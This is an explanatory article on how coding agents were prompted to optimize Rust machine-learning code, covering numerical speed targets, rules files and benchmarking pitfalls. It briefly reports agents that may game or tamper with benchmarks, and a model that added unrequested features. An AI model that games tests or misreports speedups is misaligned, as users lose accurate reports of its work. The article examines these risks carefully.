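# Getting coding agents to write Rust code faster than leading libraries

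## What Woolf reported and the background needed to follow it

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and reads the results in a loop until it determines that the task is done. Programmers mostly use agents to add features and fix bugs, but an agent can also try to speed up a working program. In September 2026, the data scientist Max Woolf reported in *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries* that agents can now produce code that runs faster than established software. He had them write standard machine-learning algorithms in Rust, a programming language chosen largely for its speed, and then optimize the code repeatedly. He reported a cumulative speedup of 2x to 20x, depending on the domain.

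He said agents can do this "if given appropriate guardrails and constraints". Simply asking was not enough, though the full title of his post, which ends with "by asking agents to make the code faster", may suggest otherwise. When Woolf told Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, to keep optimizing until the code was as fast as it could be, the agent adjusted a few settings, gained little and stopped. The large gains came after he gave the agent a numerical target and ruled out some ways of reaching it, such as tampering with the speed tests.

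Speedup means the old running time divided by the new one. In Drexel University's *What is NumPy?*, a plain Python loop that multiplies two lists of numbers takes 242 milliseconds, and a version that uses the numerical library NumPy takes 8, a speedup of about 30x. Speedups from successive rounds multiply, so a round of 1.5x followed by a round of 2x makes 3x, and an agent that gained exactly 1.2x every time would need 17 rounds to pass 20x. In his sentence about 2x to 20x, Woolf doesn't say whether he is comparing the code with the agents' own earlier versions or with the rival libraries. The difference matters because a clumsy first draft is easy to speed up twentyfold.

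### From "write better code" to Rust

The idea goes back to January 2025, when Woolf (2025) tested whether a model would improve its own code if he simply kept replying "write better code". He used Claude 3.5 Sonnet without an agent, ran the code on his laptop himself, and never gave the model the timings. He wrote the problem himself so that the model could not reproduce a memorized answer. The program had to generate a million random whole numbers from 1 to 100,000 and find the difference between the largest and smallest whose digits add up to 30. The first Python program was correct and took 657 milliseconds. It converted each number to text to add up its digits, and kept track of the smallest and largest matches.

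The model responded sensibly to the first "write better code" by computing the digit sum of every possible number once and looking the sums up in a table. In the second round it moved the work to NumPy and spread it over several processes, but the program crashed until Woolf fixed it. The third round was slightly slower than the second. In the fourth the model used numba, a tool that compiles Python functions to machine code while the program runs, and the time fell to about 6 milliseconds. In that round it also added what it called "enterprise-level features", which nobody had asked for: a metrics logger, a handler for forced shutdowns and a decorated table for the timings.

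Woolf then started again with standing instructions that spelled out what "fully optimized" meant, asked for a plan before any code, and at each round told the model that it had incurred a $100 fine for falling short. This is how the two runs compare, with every speedup measured against the original 657 milliseconds:

| Version | "Write better code" | Directed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1x | 59x |
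| Round 1 | 2.7x | 9.1x, wrong digit sums |
| Round 2 | 5.1x, after repairs | 65x, after repairs, wrong digit sums |
| Round 3 | 4.1x | 100x, after repairs, wrong digit sums |
| Round 4 | 100x | 95x, correct |

The directed run produced fast code immediately, and with far less clutter than the casual run, but it also introduced an error that the casual run did not. To speed up the digit sum, the model switched to bit operations, which split a number into base-16 digits instead of decimal ones. For the number 16, the correct sum is 1 + 6 = 7, but the new code gave 1. Three of the five directed speedups, including the best, therefore come from programs that summed the wrong digits. Woolf noticed the error and asked for a correction in the last round, which made the code slightly slower. A smaller concern is that part of the 59x speedup may come from doing less work, because the original program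 generates its random numbers inside the function that searches them, while the first directed version receives a ready-made list.

The programmer Simon Willison, in *20 posts tagged "max-woolf"*, explains why an instruction as vague as "write better code" can work. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so each new prompt is sent with a copy of the conversation so far. The instruction therefore amounts to giving the model some code and asking it for improvements, and it makes no difference that the same model wrote the code a minute earlier.

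Woolf ended the January post by suggesting Rust as the next step, since few people who care about extreme speed write in Python. In September 2026 he recalled predicting in an earlier draft that the same repeated instruction would speed up Rust code, then cutting the prediction because he knew too little Rust to back it.

In May 2025 Woolf (2025), then a senior data scientist at the media company BuzzFeed, wrote that he had found no novel use for agents and had little desire to try coding agents. He had heard of people who accidentally spent hundreds of dollars and still had a broken program. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, changed his mind. He tried it on small jobs over the Thanksgiving holiday, then on Rust projects that included an icon renderer and a physics simulation in a text terminal, and he kept raising the difficulty because the agent kept succeeding.

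Other programmers date the change to the same weeks. Willison (2026), in *27th February 2026*, described Woolf's account as one of many posts reporting that coding agents "got good in November". Another such post, *What happened in december 2025 or how I got a 40x speedup?* (mliezun, 2026), comes close to a controlled comparison. Since about August 2024, mliezun had been giving the same prompt to one model after another, asking each to speed up the interpreter of a toy programming language written in Rust. The attempts achieved little for 15 months, until the models of November and December 2025 succeeded. Better prompting cannot explain the jump, because the prompt never changed. However, this is one hobby project, and the editor that ran the models presumably also improved over those months.

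In February 2026 Woolf published his first results on machine-learning algorithms, with comparisons against existing Rust and Python libraries. He said he was not very proficient in Rust and could not vouch that the code was idiomatic. By early summer he was posting a much longer version of his optimization prompt on the forum Hacker News under the name minimaxir. He said a paragraph he had added to it led to further gains in projects he had thought were finished. In July, two months before the September post, Woolf (2026) mentioned in *Codex* that he had moved to a $100-a-month plan and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and then GPT-5.6 Sol on more ambitious projects.

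Woolf's two main accounts differ on which models wrote his Rust version of UMAP, the algorithm he most wanted to speed up. In February he wrote that he first gave it to GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, and then had its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, write a version from scratch. In September he wrote that Opus 4.5 had created the UMAP crate (a crate is a Rust package). He may have started the project more than once. He wrote the February account within weeks of the work, when it was fresher in his mind. The discrepancy does not affect the speed measurements, but it means his posts don't reliably show which model produced which gain.

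### What an agent does in one cycle

In May 2025, Woolf described agents in unglamorous terms. The model decides whether it needs a tool, supplies the inputs, and gets the result back as more text. A coding agent's tools include "edit this file" and "run this command". The feedback from these tools distinguishes an agent from the January 2025 setup. If a bare model invents a function, the user finds out later. A commenter in the forum thread *There's a thru-line to commentary from experienced programmers* (2025) explained that in an agent, the program fails to compile, the error message goes back to the model, and the model tries again, often without the user noticing.

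In an optimization cycle, the agent also measures how fast the code runs. Metaview's *Improving React page performance with AI agents* gives an example from web programming. An engineer at the company had an agent build a repeatable test of a sluggish page, ran the test three times for a baseline, and had the agent list possible improvements in a text file. In each later session, the agent picked an idea from the file, implemented it, ran the test and recorded the result. The fixes cut the page's 95th-percentile frame time, a measure of its worst stutters, by about 76%. The steps are much the same for Rust code. The agent changes the source, compiles it, runs the benchmark (a fixed workload that it times), compares the result with the baseline, and keeps or undoes the change.

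The text file was useful there because the model retains nothing between sessions. Woolf explains that even within a session, the model reprocesses the entire conversation at every turn, which makes long runs steadily more expensive.

Willison (2026), in *13th March 2026*, argues that "make it faster" becomes an actionable goal once an agent has a benchmarking script. Woolf's experience only partly supports this, because his UMAP project already had benchmarks when he gave the vague instruction that failed. Benchmarks alone were not enough for Opus 4.5.

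### Rust, Python and the libraries in between

Python doesn't require programmers to declare types, which makes it pleasant to use but slow. A line such as `c = a + b` may add two numbers, join two pieces of text or concatenate two lists, and the interpreter, the program that executes Python code, has to determine which every time it reaches the line, even if a loop repeats it a million times. In C, the programmer declares the types in advance. *Introduction to numpy* explains that this lets the compiler predict how much memory each operation needs and produce optimized machine code before the program starts. Rust works the same way in this respect.

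In *Analyzing Data 180,000x Faster with Rust*, Crichton describes a search over 2.5 billion combinations of questions. His Python code took 36 milliseconds per combination, so the full search would have taken 2.9 years. At the speedup in his title, it would take under nine minutes. But he says that he was comparing highly optimized Rust with ordinary notebook Python, and that there were many ways to make the Python faster.

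Serious Python libraries already use those methods. NumPy passes whole arrays to pre-compiled C code, so the slow interpreter issues one instruction and the loop runs at close to the speed of C. For matrix arithmetic it relies on BLAS, a standard set of routines that began as a Fortran library in 1979 and now has versions tuned to particular processors. The other libraries Woolf set out to beat also run compiled code. The core of xgboost is C++, and hdbscan uses Cython, a dialect of Python that a tool translates into C. The Python package umap-learn is a partial exception, since it is written in Python and uses numba to compile the heavy parts. In all these cases a rewrite in Rust replaces machine code with other machine code, so the easy speedup of 30 or 100 times is gone, and any gain has to come from doing less work or using the processor better. Woolf called it arrogant to assume he could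 beat algorithms that people had been refining for over a decade, most of them in languages as fast as Rust.

A data scientist who gets fast Rust code still wants to use it from Python, and the PyO3 crate makes this possible. The programmer marks a Rust function for export, a build tool compiles it into a module, and Python imports the module like any other. PyO3 converts the arguments and results between the two languages. Each call from Python to Rust adds a little time, so this works best when Python passes a large table in one call. Polars, a popular data library, and pydantic, which checks the format of data, both work this way.

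Woolf also forbade unsafe code whenever possible, and conceded that this might make the code somewhat slower. Normally the Rust compiler rejects any program in which one part could change or free a piece of memory while another part is still using it. Inside a block marked `unsafe`, the programmer can perform five additional operations, such as following a raw pointer, which is a memory address that the compiler cannot guarantee is valid. Brown University's *Unsafe Rust* stresses that the keyword leaves Rust's other safety checks on, but a mistake in one of those five operations can corrupt memory silently. Unsafe code can be faster because it can skip some checks, such as the one safe Rust usually makes to confirm that a position lies within a list before reading from it. A ban is a simple precaution when an agent writes thousands of lines that its user cannot fully review. However, Woolf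 let the agents import other crates, which may contain unsafe blocks.

### The four algorithms

Much of Woolf's work involves embeddings. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a model assigns to a text or image, so that similar items get similar lists. Each list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number.

**Exact nearest-neighbour search** takes one vector and finds the stored vectors most similar to it, usually measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If every vector has length 1, the cosine equals the dot product, q₁x₁ + q₂x₂ + … + q_dx_d, which is quick to compute. Woolf's *nndex*, a package that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex mostly wrote and Woolf reviewed, uses this standard shortcut. "Exact" means that the search checks every stored vector, so the work grows in proportion to the collection's size. For 32,254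 vectors of 768 numbers each, one query takes about 25 million multiplications, and in a test that Woolf ran in early 2025, NumPy took 1.08 milliseconds. In that time it read about 99 megabytes of data, a rate of over 90 gigabytes a second, so a rival that reads the same data may be limited by the speed of the computer's memory even if its arithmetic is faster than NumPy's.

**UMAP** draws a map of such a collection, usually in two dimensions, on which similar items sit close together. It finds each point's nearest neighbours, links them in a network, then moves the points around the map over many passes, pulling linked points together and pushing others apart. Both stages take a lot of computation. The largest dataset in Woolf's benchmarks has 100,000 points, which form about 5 billion pairs, so practical versions find approximate neighbours instead of comparing every pair.

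**HDBSCAN** groups points into clusters by finding regions where they lie densely. It determines the number of clusters itself and leaves stray points unassigned. It estimates the density around each point, then joins all the points into a tree by the shortest density-adjusted links, which in the worst case again means considering every pair.

**Gradient-boosted decision trees** predict a value, such as a price, from a table of known cases. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the columns of the table, and each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier trees. Training is slow because the program must test many possible questions at every branch of every tree and finish each tree before starting the next.

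## Setting up the code, the rules and the benchmarks

### What to start from

The choice of starting code affects both how much an agent can optimize and how to interpret the final speedup. For UMAP, Woolf had Claude Opus 4.5 write the algorithm from scratch with few dependencies, rather than add Python support to a fork (a separately developed copy) of umap-rs, an existing Rust crate. Woolf did this partly as an experiment and partly so that the agent could optimize at as low a level as possible. An agent can change how its own code lays out numbers in memory or merge two loops, but it can't do that inside an imported crate without copying the crate into the project.

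Woolf did not follow this strictly. He later had the agent add two crates, faer for linear algebra and simsimd for SIMD operations, in which one processor instruction handles several numbers at once.

Starting from scratch makes the speedup harder to interpret because the baseline is the agent's own first draft. With a fork of umap-rs, a 2x speedup would have meant twice as fast as a crate that other people could already use.

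Rewriting from scratch also throws away old bug fixes. In *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust*, Danjou argues that working code is full of fixes that look pointless until someone remembers the odd case behind them. He therefore distinguishes a port, which translates existing behaviour into another language, from a rewrite, which starts afresh. His company, Mergify, ported its command-line tool from Python to Rust one command at a time, in more than forty batches of changes, and kept the old tests.

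Existing tests protect a port only if they stay as strict when translated. When Anthropic ported the core of its API from Python to Rust, Claude wrote a first version in about a week, but checking it took months. According to menow.fr's *Claude a aidé Anthropic à réécrire son API*, about 98% of the tests passed in April, yet only about a quarter of the inputs matched when the team compared the two versions on traffic. The engineers found more than a hundred places where the ported tests were less strict than the originals. Companies are still attempting very large ports, and *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes one that came to 800,000 lines of production Rust.

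Porting only the slow functions is a much smaller job. *Fast-anything accelera Python fino a 116 volte*, from ilSoftware.it, describes *fast-anything*, an open-source tool by EL4CTEO for programs that spend most of their time in a small part of their code. The `scan` command profiles the program and ranks its functions by how much time they take and how easily they could move to Rust. The `port` command records up to 500 real calls to a function, with their inputs and results, and generates a small Rust project with written instructions. A coding agent or a programmer then writes the Rust, `verify` checks it against the original behaviour, and `bench` measures the speedup. In EL4CTEO's own example, a Python program's running time fell from 4.91 seconds to 42 milliseconds, a speedup of 116x.

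Few programs would gain that much, because everything outside the ported function still runs at its old speed. If the function accounts for a fraction p of the running time and becomes s times faster, the whole program speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If a function takes 90% of the running time and becomes 116 times faster, the whole program becomes only about 9.3 times faster. The method works best for functions that always return the same result for the same input and exchange simple data, such as numbers and text. It would probably do little for umap-learn, because numba already compiles its heavy functions. The agent's code also has to accept data in whatever form the rest of the program stores it, which rules out some of the low-level changes that Woolf wanted to allow.

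### The rules file

Woolf's rules file began as a set of rules for Python, which he asked Opus 4.5 to write. He added a rule whenever an agent did something he disliked, such as using emoji, and later told Opus 4.5 to convert the file for Rust. He published the result as *Rust AGENTS.md* (2026) under his forum name, minimaxir. Much of the file, including its rules about web design, passwords and comments, has nothing to do with speed.

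The agent must run clippy, Rust's standard linter, which checks source code for common mistakes and clumsy constructions, and follow its suggestions. Under Woolf's rules, code that produces any clippy warnings is not ready to commit. Chromium, the open-source browser project behind Google Chrome, lets its engineers overrule clippy when they think it is wrong. The rules for GN, a build tool from Google, also allow exceptions, but only with the user's permission and a comment giving the reason. Woolf has good reason to be stricter than Chromium, because he doesn't know Rust well enough to be sure when a warning is mistaken.

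The rules against needless copying affect speed directly. A Rust function can borrow data, using it where it already sits in memory, or clone it, making a second copy. Cloning is an easy way to satisfy the compiler when two parts of a program need the same data, so careless code often does it a lot. Woolf tells the agent to borrow where possible, to make every clone explicit, and to reserve enough memory for a list when its length is known in advance. His largest benchmark uses a table with 100,000 rows of 768 numbers, so if each number occupies four bytes, one unnecessary clone of the table copies 307 megabytes.

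Woolf also forbids benchmarks with the compiler setting `target-cpu=native`, which produces code for the machine's exact processor. He gives no reason in the file, but the setting can make a program faster on its author's computer and unusable on an older one. Without it, the benchmark more closely measures the package other people would download.

In the file, Woolf allows unsafe code where "absolutely necessary", with a written explanation of why it is safe, but in his optimization prompt he told the agent not to add any. How much avoiding unsafe code slows the program depends on the loop. When a loop does only one multiplication per number, safe Rust's check on each list position can take a noticeable share of the time and can also prevent the compiler from using SIMD instructions.

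However, the compiler removes the check when it can prove that the position is valid. This is easiest with iterators, which step through a list without using positions, and Woolf favours them over hand-written loops in his file. The proof is harder when a program jumps around in memory, as UMAP does when it follows links from one point to its neighbours. Calling a C library directly also requires unsafe code, so an agent that isn't allowed to write any has to import a crate that wraps the library.

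Some of the rules conflict. The file starts by requiring all code to be "fully optimized" and ends by putting clarity and maintainability above cleverness. It also requires importing a small crate whenever this would save a lot of code, although Woolf wanted few dependencies in the UMAP project. He reports that Opus followed every rule in his Python file, and suspects that such files may be the main difference between people who get good results from agents and people who don't. His evidence is that he could easily tell when he had forgotten to include the file. He did not compare speeds on the same task with and without it.

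### How criterion measures speed

Microsoft's Rust training material lists several problems with timing a function by running it once. The first run is often unusually slow, a single timing doesn't show how much timings vary, and there is no earlier result to compare it with. Woolf's agents used the Criterion crate, which is the usual solution for small Rust benchmarks.

Criterion first warms up by running the function repeatedly, for three seconds by default. This loads the data into the processor's cache, a small and very fast memory. It then collects samples, each the total time for a batch of runs. The example in Criterion.rs' *Command-Line Output* has 100 samples, with batches of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 runs, for a total of 5,050 runs. Batches are necessary because a computer's clock advances in steps, and one step may last longer than the function does. Criterion fits a straight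 line to the batch times, and the slope of the line is the time per run. A poor fit suggests that the function does a different amount of work from run to run.

In the example, criterion estimates 2.531 milliseconds per run, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.509 to 2.555. It finds the interval by bootstrap resampling, which means drawing a new set of samples at random from the ones it collected, allowing repeats, and recalculating the time. It does this 100,000 times, and the middle 95% of the estimates form the interval.

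Criterion also saves each result and compares the next one with it. It calculates a p-value, which is roughly how often chance alone would produce a difference this large if the speed had not changed. To report an improvement or a regression, it needs a p-value below 0.05 and a confidence interval that lies entirely outside a noise threshold, by default 2% in either direction. The documentation gives four examples:

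| Change in running time (95% interval) | p-value | Criterion's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3% to −36.5% | 0.00 | Improved |
| +40.8% to +47.8% | 0.00 | Regressed |
| −1.8% to +3.5% | 0.52 | No change detected |
| −0.7% to +7.5% | 0.04 | Within noise threshold |

The first row amounts to a speedup of about 1.6x, but the code had not changed. In the documentation's example, both the improvement and the regression came from switching a laptop between battery and wall power. Criterion can detect a difference between two sets of timings but can't determine whether the code caused it.

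Criterion normally compares each run with the one before, so it can miss a series of small slowdowns. Ten successive slowdowns of 1.5% would each fall within the noise threshold, even though together they make the program 16% slower. To avoid this, Woolf had the agent run the benchmarks before it changed anything and compare every later result with that first run, which he called the "True Performance Baseline".

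### Why input sizes must vary

In his first UMAP prompt, Woolf required benchmarks with inputs of up to 100,000 rows by 768 columns, on both the ordinary processor and the graphics processor (GPU). He reasoned that an optimization for small datasets may not work for large ones, and vice versa. Comparing every pair of points is quick for 1,000 points, but 100,000 points form 10,000 times as many pairs. The larger table also takes up 307 megabytes, so the processor has to read it from main memory, which is slower than the cache. A table of 1,000 rows takes up about 3 megabytes and fits in the cache of many processors.

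Fixed overhead has the opposite effect, because it matters most on small inputs. Woolf's search package nndex can use the GPU, but this mostly doesn't help below 100,000 rows, because handing the work to the GPU takes longer than the search. An agent that saw only benchmarks with 10,000 rows would have good reason to drop GPU support. If all the benchmarks had a million rows, it might use the GPU for everything.

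However, large inputs slow down every round of optimization. If one UMAP run takes 10 seconds, collecting 100 samples takes nearly 17 minutes, even with only one run per sample. The user can tell criterion to collect fewer samples, but this widens the confidence interval and makes small gains harder to detect.

### How measurements go wrong by accident

Agents sometimes game a benchmark deliberately. Woolf describes two ways they can also spoil one while following every instruction, and he added rules to prevent both.

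One is caching, which means storing a result for later use. Criterion runs the same function on the same input many times, so if the code stores its answer, it does the work once and the benchmark then times the lookup. A cache may still be useful to people who repeat their queries, so Woolf's rule is to switch it off during benchmarks but keep it in the program.

The other is running several benchmarks at the same time on one machine. Two programs that each try to use every processor core may each take twice as long as they would alone. If an agent measures the baseline this way and later runs the benchmark by itself, unchanged code appears 2x faster.

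The compiler can cause a similar error. Benchmarks often call a function with a fixed input, and the Rust compiler may work out the answer in advance and put it directly into the program. Rust's `black_box` function prevents this by hiding the input from the compiler. Criterion applies it automatically to inputs passed as benchmark parameters, but otherwise the programmer may need to add it, according to criterion's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

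The machine also affects timings, because processors slow down when they get hot and the operating system interrupts programs to run others. Inria's *how to benchmark 2026* (2026), a guide from the French computer science institute, advises plugging in a laptop and fixing its processor at a moderate speed, typically 2 GHz, so that heat does not slow it further. Timings that steadily rise or fall over repeated runs are a warning sign. The guide's tool for fixing the speed runs on Linux, but Woolf ran his published February comparisons on a MacBook Pro.

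Repeating a benchmark does not reveal every error. The guide's author and a colleague, Basile Clément, found a gap of about 10% between two programs that should have been equally fast. The cause was the position of the machine code in memory, which stays the same on every run of a program. They confirmed this by building 16 copies of the program with irrelevant constants added to shift the code. Criterion's developers also warn that reordering lines can lead the compiler to optimize a function differently. A single gain of 5% may therefore have nothing to do with the idea behind the change, though effects of this size can't explain a speedup of 2x.

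Inria also warns against comparing measurements from separate runs, because conditions may have changed. Woolf's fixed baseline has this problem if the agent works for hours, since the machine may be cool at the start and hot by the end. It is safer to keep a copy of the original code and time it again immediately before or after the new version.

### Counting instructions instead of seconds

Counting the instructions that the processor executes is one way to avoid most timing noise. Anthropic did this in August 2026, during a two-week effort to speed up its claude.ai website and desktop app. *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* (Wang, Attard and G., 2026) reports thirteen measurements of tasks such as opening the app or sending a message. The speedups ranged from 1.5x to 19x, and their geometric mean (the thirteenth root of their product) was 3.1x. The ordinary average would have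 been higher, at 4.1x, mostly because of the 19x result.

Claude, running on an internal model roughly comparable to Opus 5.5, did much of the work, while engineers set the goals and approved every change. The team wanted Claude to test its ideas overnight without waiting for data from real users, so Attard asked it what they could measure instead of elapsed time. For code that runs outside a browser, Claude suggested combining Valgrind, which can count the instructions a program executes, with a setting that makes JavaScript run more predictably, so that a single run would be enough and no statistics would be needed. Valgrind could not do this inside the browser, so Claude proposed other counts that don't depend on the clock, such as how often the page recalculates its layout.

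Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* reports that running 48% fewer instructions cut the elapsed time of one heavily used piece of code by 78%. The team then added an automatic check that rejected any change that raised the instruction count again. A check based on elapsed time would be unreliable, especially on rented cloud machines, where the developers of the timing tool criterion advise against trusting its results. For Rust code, they recommend Iai, which counts instructions and memory accesses.

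The website is mostly a JavaScript project, but the same method works for Rust and has the same limitations. If a program does one thing at a time, its running time is the number of instructions multiplied by the average time each one takes. In Anthropic's example, the drop in instruction count alone would give a speedup of 1.9x, but the actual speedup was 4.5x. The average instruction must therefore have taken less than half as long as before, a change that instruction counts don't measure.

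Much of that difference can come from memory. An instruction may take a few processor cycles if its data is in the cache and hundreds if the data has to come from main memory, but either way it adds one to the instruction count. In nearest-neighbour search, reading the stored vectors can take longer than the arithmetic, so an agent could halve the instruction count and barely improve the speed. SIMD can also make the count misleading, because an instruction that multiplies eight numbers counts the same as one that multiplies two, even if the program spends most of its time waiting for the numbers to arrive.

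Instruction counts also don't reflect the speedup from parallel work. If an agent divides a job among eight cores, the program may finish several times sooner, but the total instruction count stays about the same or rises slightly because the cores have to coordinate. A check like Anthropic's would reject that change. Woolf's rules file asks for parallel code, so his projects need elapsed time as the main measure, with instruction counts to catch regressions in single-core code.

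## The instruction to go faster: wording, numerical targets and repetition

### From an open request to a target

At first Woolf suggested optimizations for his UMAP crate himself, such as a faster linear algebra library. After the agent made each change, he reran the benchmarks by hand to check that nothing had become slower. This soon became tedious. Once he trusted the agent not to delete the project by accident, he told it to repeat the cycle on its own until the benchmarks stopped improving and the crate was "as fast as it can be".

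The agent changed only a few settings, which Woolf blamed on a lazy model and an ambiguous phrase. Under that wording, an agent that tries only weak ideas has arguably done what he asked once the benchmarks stop improving, which will happen almost immediately.

Woolf's next prompt set a pass-or-fail test. The agent had to run the CPU benchmarks on the unchanged code, then make every benchmark at least 1.2x faster than this baseline, and "ideally as fast as possible". It could use any technique, including new crates, except adding unsafe code or tampering with the benchmarks. After each round it had to print its results relative to the baseline, and continue until the results converged and it had no ideas left. Woolf also asked for quick, high-impact changes first and told the agent not to overthink them. This time the agent reached 1.2x and kept going. By his account, it stopped early only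 when it could not meet a target.

A 1.2x speedup is a modest goal, since it only shortens a 10-second job to 8.3 seconds. But it is well above criterion's 2% noise threshold, and above the 10% that chance differences in memory layout can produce, so an agent is unlikely to reach it on every benchmark by luck. Woolf asked for 1.2x on every benchmark. If he had asked for an average of 1.2x, the agent could have met the target by speeding up the largest inputs a lot and slowing down the small ones.

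### Why a target might help

Woolf thinks the pass/fail target made the difference, but he did not test it separately. The successful prompt also required a fresh baseline and regular progress reports, and explicitly allowed new crates. Any of these might have helped. The instruction to keep repeating probably wasn't decisive, because both prompts included it.

One possible explanation is that a target gives the agent less discretion about when to stop. To make code "as fast as it can be", the agent has to judge how fast the code could be, which nobody knows in advance, whereas checking for a 1.2x speedup only requires comparing two benchmark results. Woolf also points out that companies train coding models heavily on pass/fail problems, which generally don't include optimization. A numerical target may therefore make optimization more like the tasks the models were trained on. Both explanations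 are conjecture.

Neither of them explains why the agent kept going after it had passed the 1.2x target. Presumably it did so because of the open-ended parts of the prompt, "ideally as fast as possible" and the instruction to repeat until convergence. If so, the target gets the agent past its first few weak ideas, and the open-ended parts keep it working afterwards. A prompt with only the target might then produce exactly 1.2x.

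Anthropic's engineers had a similar experience when they sped up claude.ai. According to Help Net Security, Claude worked best when it had a number to beat. This, too, was an impression from a busy project, without a comparison group.

Sentry's *Finding performance wins in our own traces with a coding agent* offers some evidence on the other side. An engineer at the software-monitoring company says that prompts for recent models can be much less specific. The engineer gave Claude Opus 5.5 requests as short as "look for database heavy issues", with no target. The resulting fixes, most of them one or two lines long, removed hundreds of millions of database queries a week.

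However, Claude had access to Sentry's traces, which record how long each step of a request takes and how often it runs, so it could start with the steps that took the most time. The engineer then chose which problems to pursue and asked follow-up questions, such as whether a change was risky. The code also contained obvious waste, including a webhook that ran the same 140-millisecond query twice. Short prompts may well be enough to find such waste, but it is less clear how an agent given one would know when to stop improving an algorithm that has no obvious flaw.

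Woolf still writes long prompts in a separate file, with capitals and bold type for the important rules. He argues that newer models follow such details better, which makes the details more valuable. Small additions can change what an agent works on. Luu found in *The benchmarkpocalypse* that it helped to mention that a hidden benchmark would also judge the code.

### The eight-step plan

By February 2026 Woolf had turned his approach into a sequence of eight prompts, which he used to start each machine-learning project:

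1. Write the package to a detailed specification, then create benchmarks with typical input sizes.
2. Clean up the code and optimize it further.
3. Look for extreme cases that the algorithm handles badly. For each, write a sentence that describes the problem, a possible solution and the size of the likely gain.
4. Use these findings to make all benchmarks run at "60% or quicker (1.4x faster)". Repeat until the results converge, without tailoring the code to the benchmark inputs.
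5. Aim for the same target again by adapting the code to the properties of the input data and dividing the work better among processor threads.
6. Add Python bindings with PyO3.
7. Write benchmarks in Python and compare the package with an existing one.
8. Accuse the agent of possibly cheating, and have it bring its output closer to that of a trusted implementation.

Here the agent has to diagnose the code before it gets a target. In step 3 it writes down its ideas and estimates how much each would help. In step 5 Woolf suggests the flamegraph crate, which charts how much running time each function takes. An agent with that chart can see that a function takes only 2% of the time and leave it alone.

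Woolf reports that the plan consistently produced speedups of at least 2x to 3x. He credits the combination of the rules file, the speed target and the accuracy requirement.

The target wrongly equates 60% of the old running time with a 1.4x speedup. Running in 60% of the time is a 1.67x speedup (1/0.6), and a 1.4x speedup leaves 71% of the time. Woolf seems to have added the 40% reduction in time to 1. An agent could reasonably report success at 1.4x, or it could aim for 60% and work considerably harder. The plan has two rounds with this target, so the total speedup would be 1.96x on the looser reading and 2.78x on the stricter one. Woolf's 2x to 3x is close to that range, but this may be a coincidence, because step 2 also includes optimization and an agent can overshoot.

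### How rounds add up

Because speedups multiply, even small targets can lead to large totals. Four rounds of 1.2x make 2.07x. The table gives the number of successful rounds needed to reach three totals, if every round just meets its target:

| Target per round | Running time left after one round | Rounds to reach 2x | Rounds to reach 6x | Rounds to reach 20x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 83% | 4 | 10 | 17 |
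| 1.4x | 71% | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 1.67x | 60% | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A "round" is one run of the prompt with a new baseline. Within a run, the agent compares every change with the baseline it measured at the start, so four 5% speedups together meet the 1.2x target once. The total speedup starts to compound when the user repeats the prompt and the agent measures the improved code as its new baseline.

Later rounds are harder in practice, so seventeen equal rounds are unlikely. If a program takes 100 seconds, the first 1.2x round has to save about 17 seconds. The tenth has to save about 3 seconds from a program that now takes 19, and by then the agent has used its best ideas. Woolf also says his gains improved with each new generation of models, so part of the cumulative 20x came from better models rather than from repeating the request.

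A single request can also produce a large gain. When Woolf first compared his gradient-boosting crate with treeboost, an existing Rust crate, treeboost was 4x faster. He told Claude Opus 4.6 to optimize his crate until it won every benchmark against treeboost. The agent succeeded, so the speedup on that first comparison must have been more than 4x. A rival's time has one advantage over an arbitrary multiple as a target, which is that somebody has already achieved it. But it stops being useful once the crate is in the lead, which is where Woolf wanted his to be.

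### Codex first, then Opus

Woolf was not satisfied with a 2x to 3x speedup, so he used two companies' models in turn. He asked Codex, OpenAI's coding model, to cut the benchmarks' running times to 60% of what they were, then gave Claude Opus the same instruction. Finally, he had Opus bring the output closer to that of a trusted implementation without slowing any benchmark by more than 5%.

Codex often made the code 1.5x to 2x faster, and Opus then sped it up by more than Codex had. Woolf says this happened with all the Rust code he tested. His icon renderer and word-cloud generator each became 6x faster in total. If Codex made those two projects 1.5x to 2x faster, as it often did, Opus made them a further 3x to 4x faster.

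Different models may find different optimizations, but Woolf's test can't show this because he does not report running Codex twice, Opus twice, or Opus before Codex. Perhaps Opus was the better optimizer and would have gained the full 6x by itself. A second session with the same model might also have helped, because the agent would start without a long conversation in which it had already concluded that nothing was left to improve. Both 6x results are also relative to crates that Opus 4.5 had written.

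The uncertainty hardly matters to someone with access to both models, since a second pass is easy to try, but it would matter to someone deciding whether to pay for a second subscription.

### When the agent runs out of ideas

With all these prompts, the agent eventually reaches convergence, when further rounds no longer improve the benchmarks. In June 2026 Woolf, posting as minimaxir, said that adding a paragraph to his prompt had produced further gains after this point, though he gave no figures. In it he told the agent that the problem was very difficult and that traditional approaches would fail to reach the target. He encouraged it to make radical low-level changes and invent completely new algorithms.

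Woolf could not have known that traditional approaches would fail, but he presumably wanted to stop the agent from giving up after trying the textbook methods. He also banned importing similar implementations from other crates, so the agent could use an existing linear-algebra crate but not an existing UMAP one. Without this rule, the agent might most easily meet a speed target by wrapping the fastest existing crate, and the result could then hardly be faster than that crate.

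The prompt is not very consistent. Woolf forbids any regressions, then allows accuracy to fall by up to 5%. He asks for unprecedented algorithms and, at the end, for quick wins without overthinking. He has acknowledged that the prompt has flaws, but said that "if it works it works".

If the new paragraph caused the gains, the agent had converged earlier because it ran out of ideas it considered worth trying, even though other ideas would have worked. But Woolf was also moving to newer models during 2026, and he does not report rerunning the old prompt for comparison. A newer model might have found the same improvements without the encouragement.

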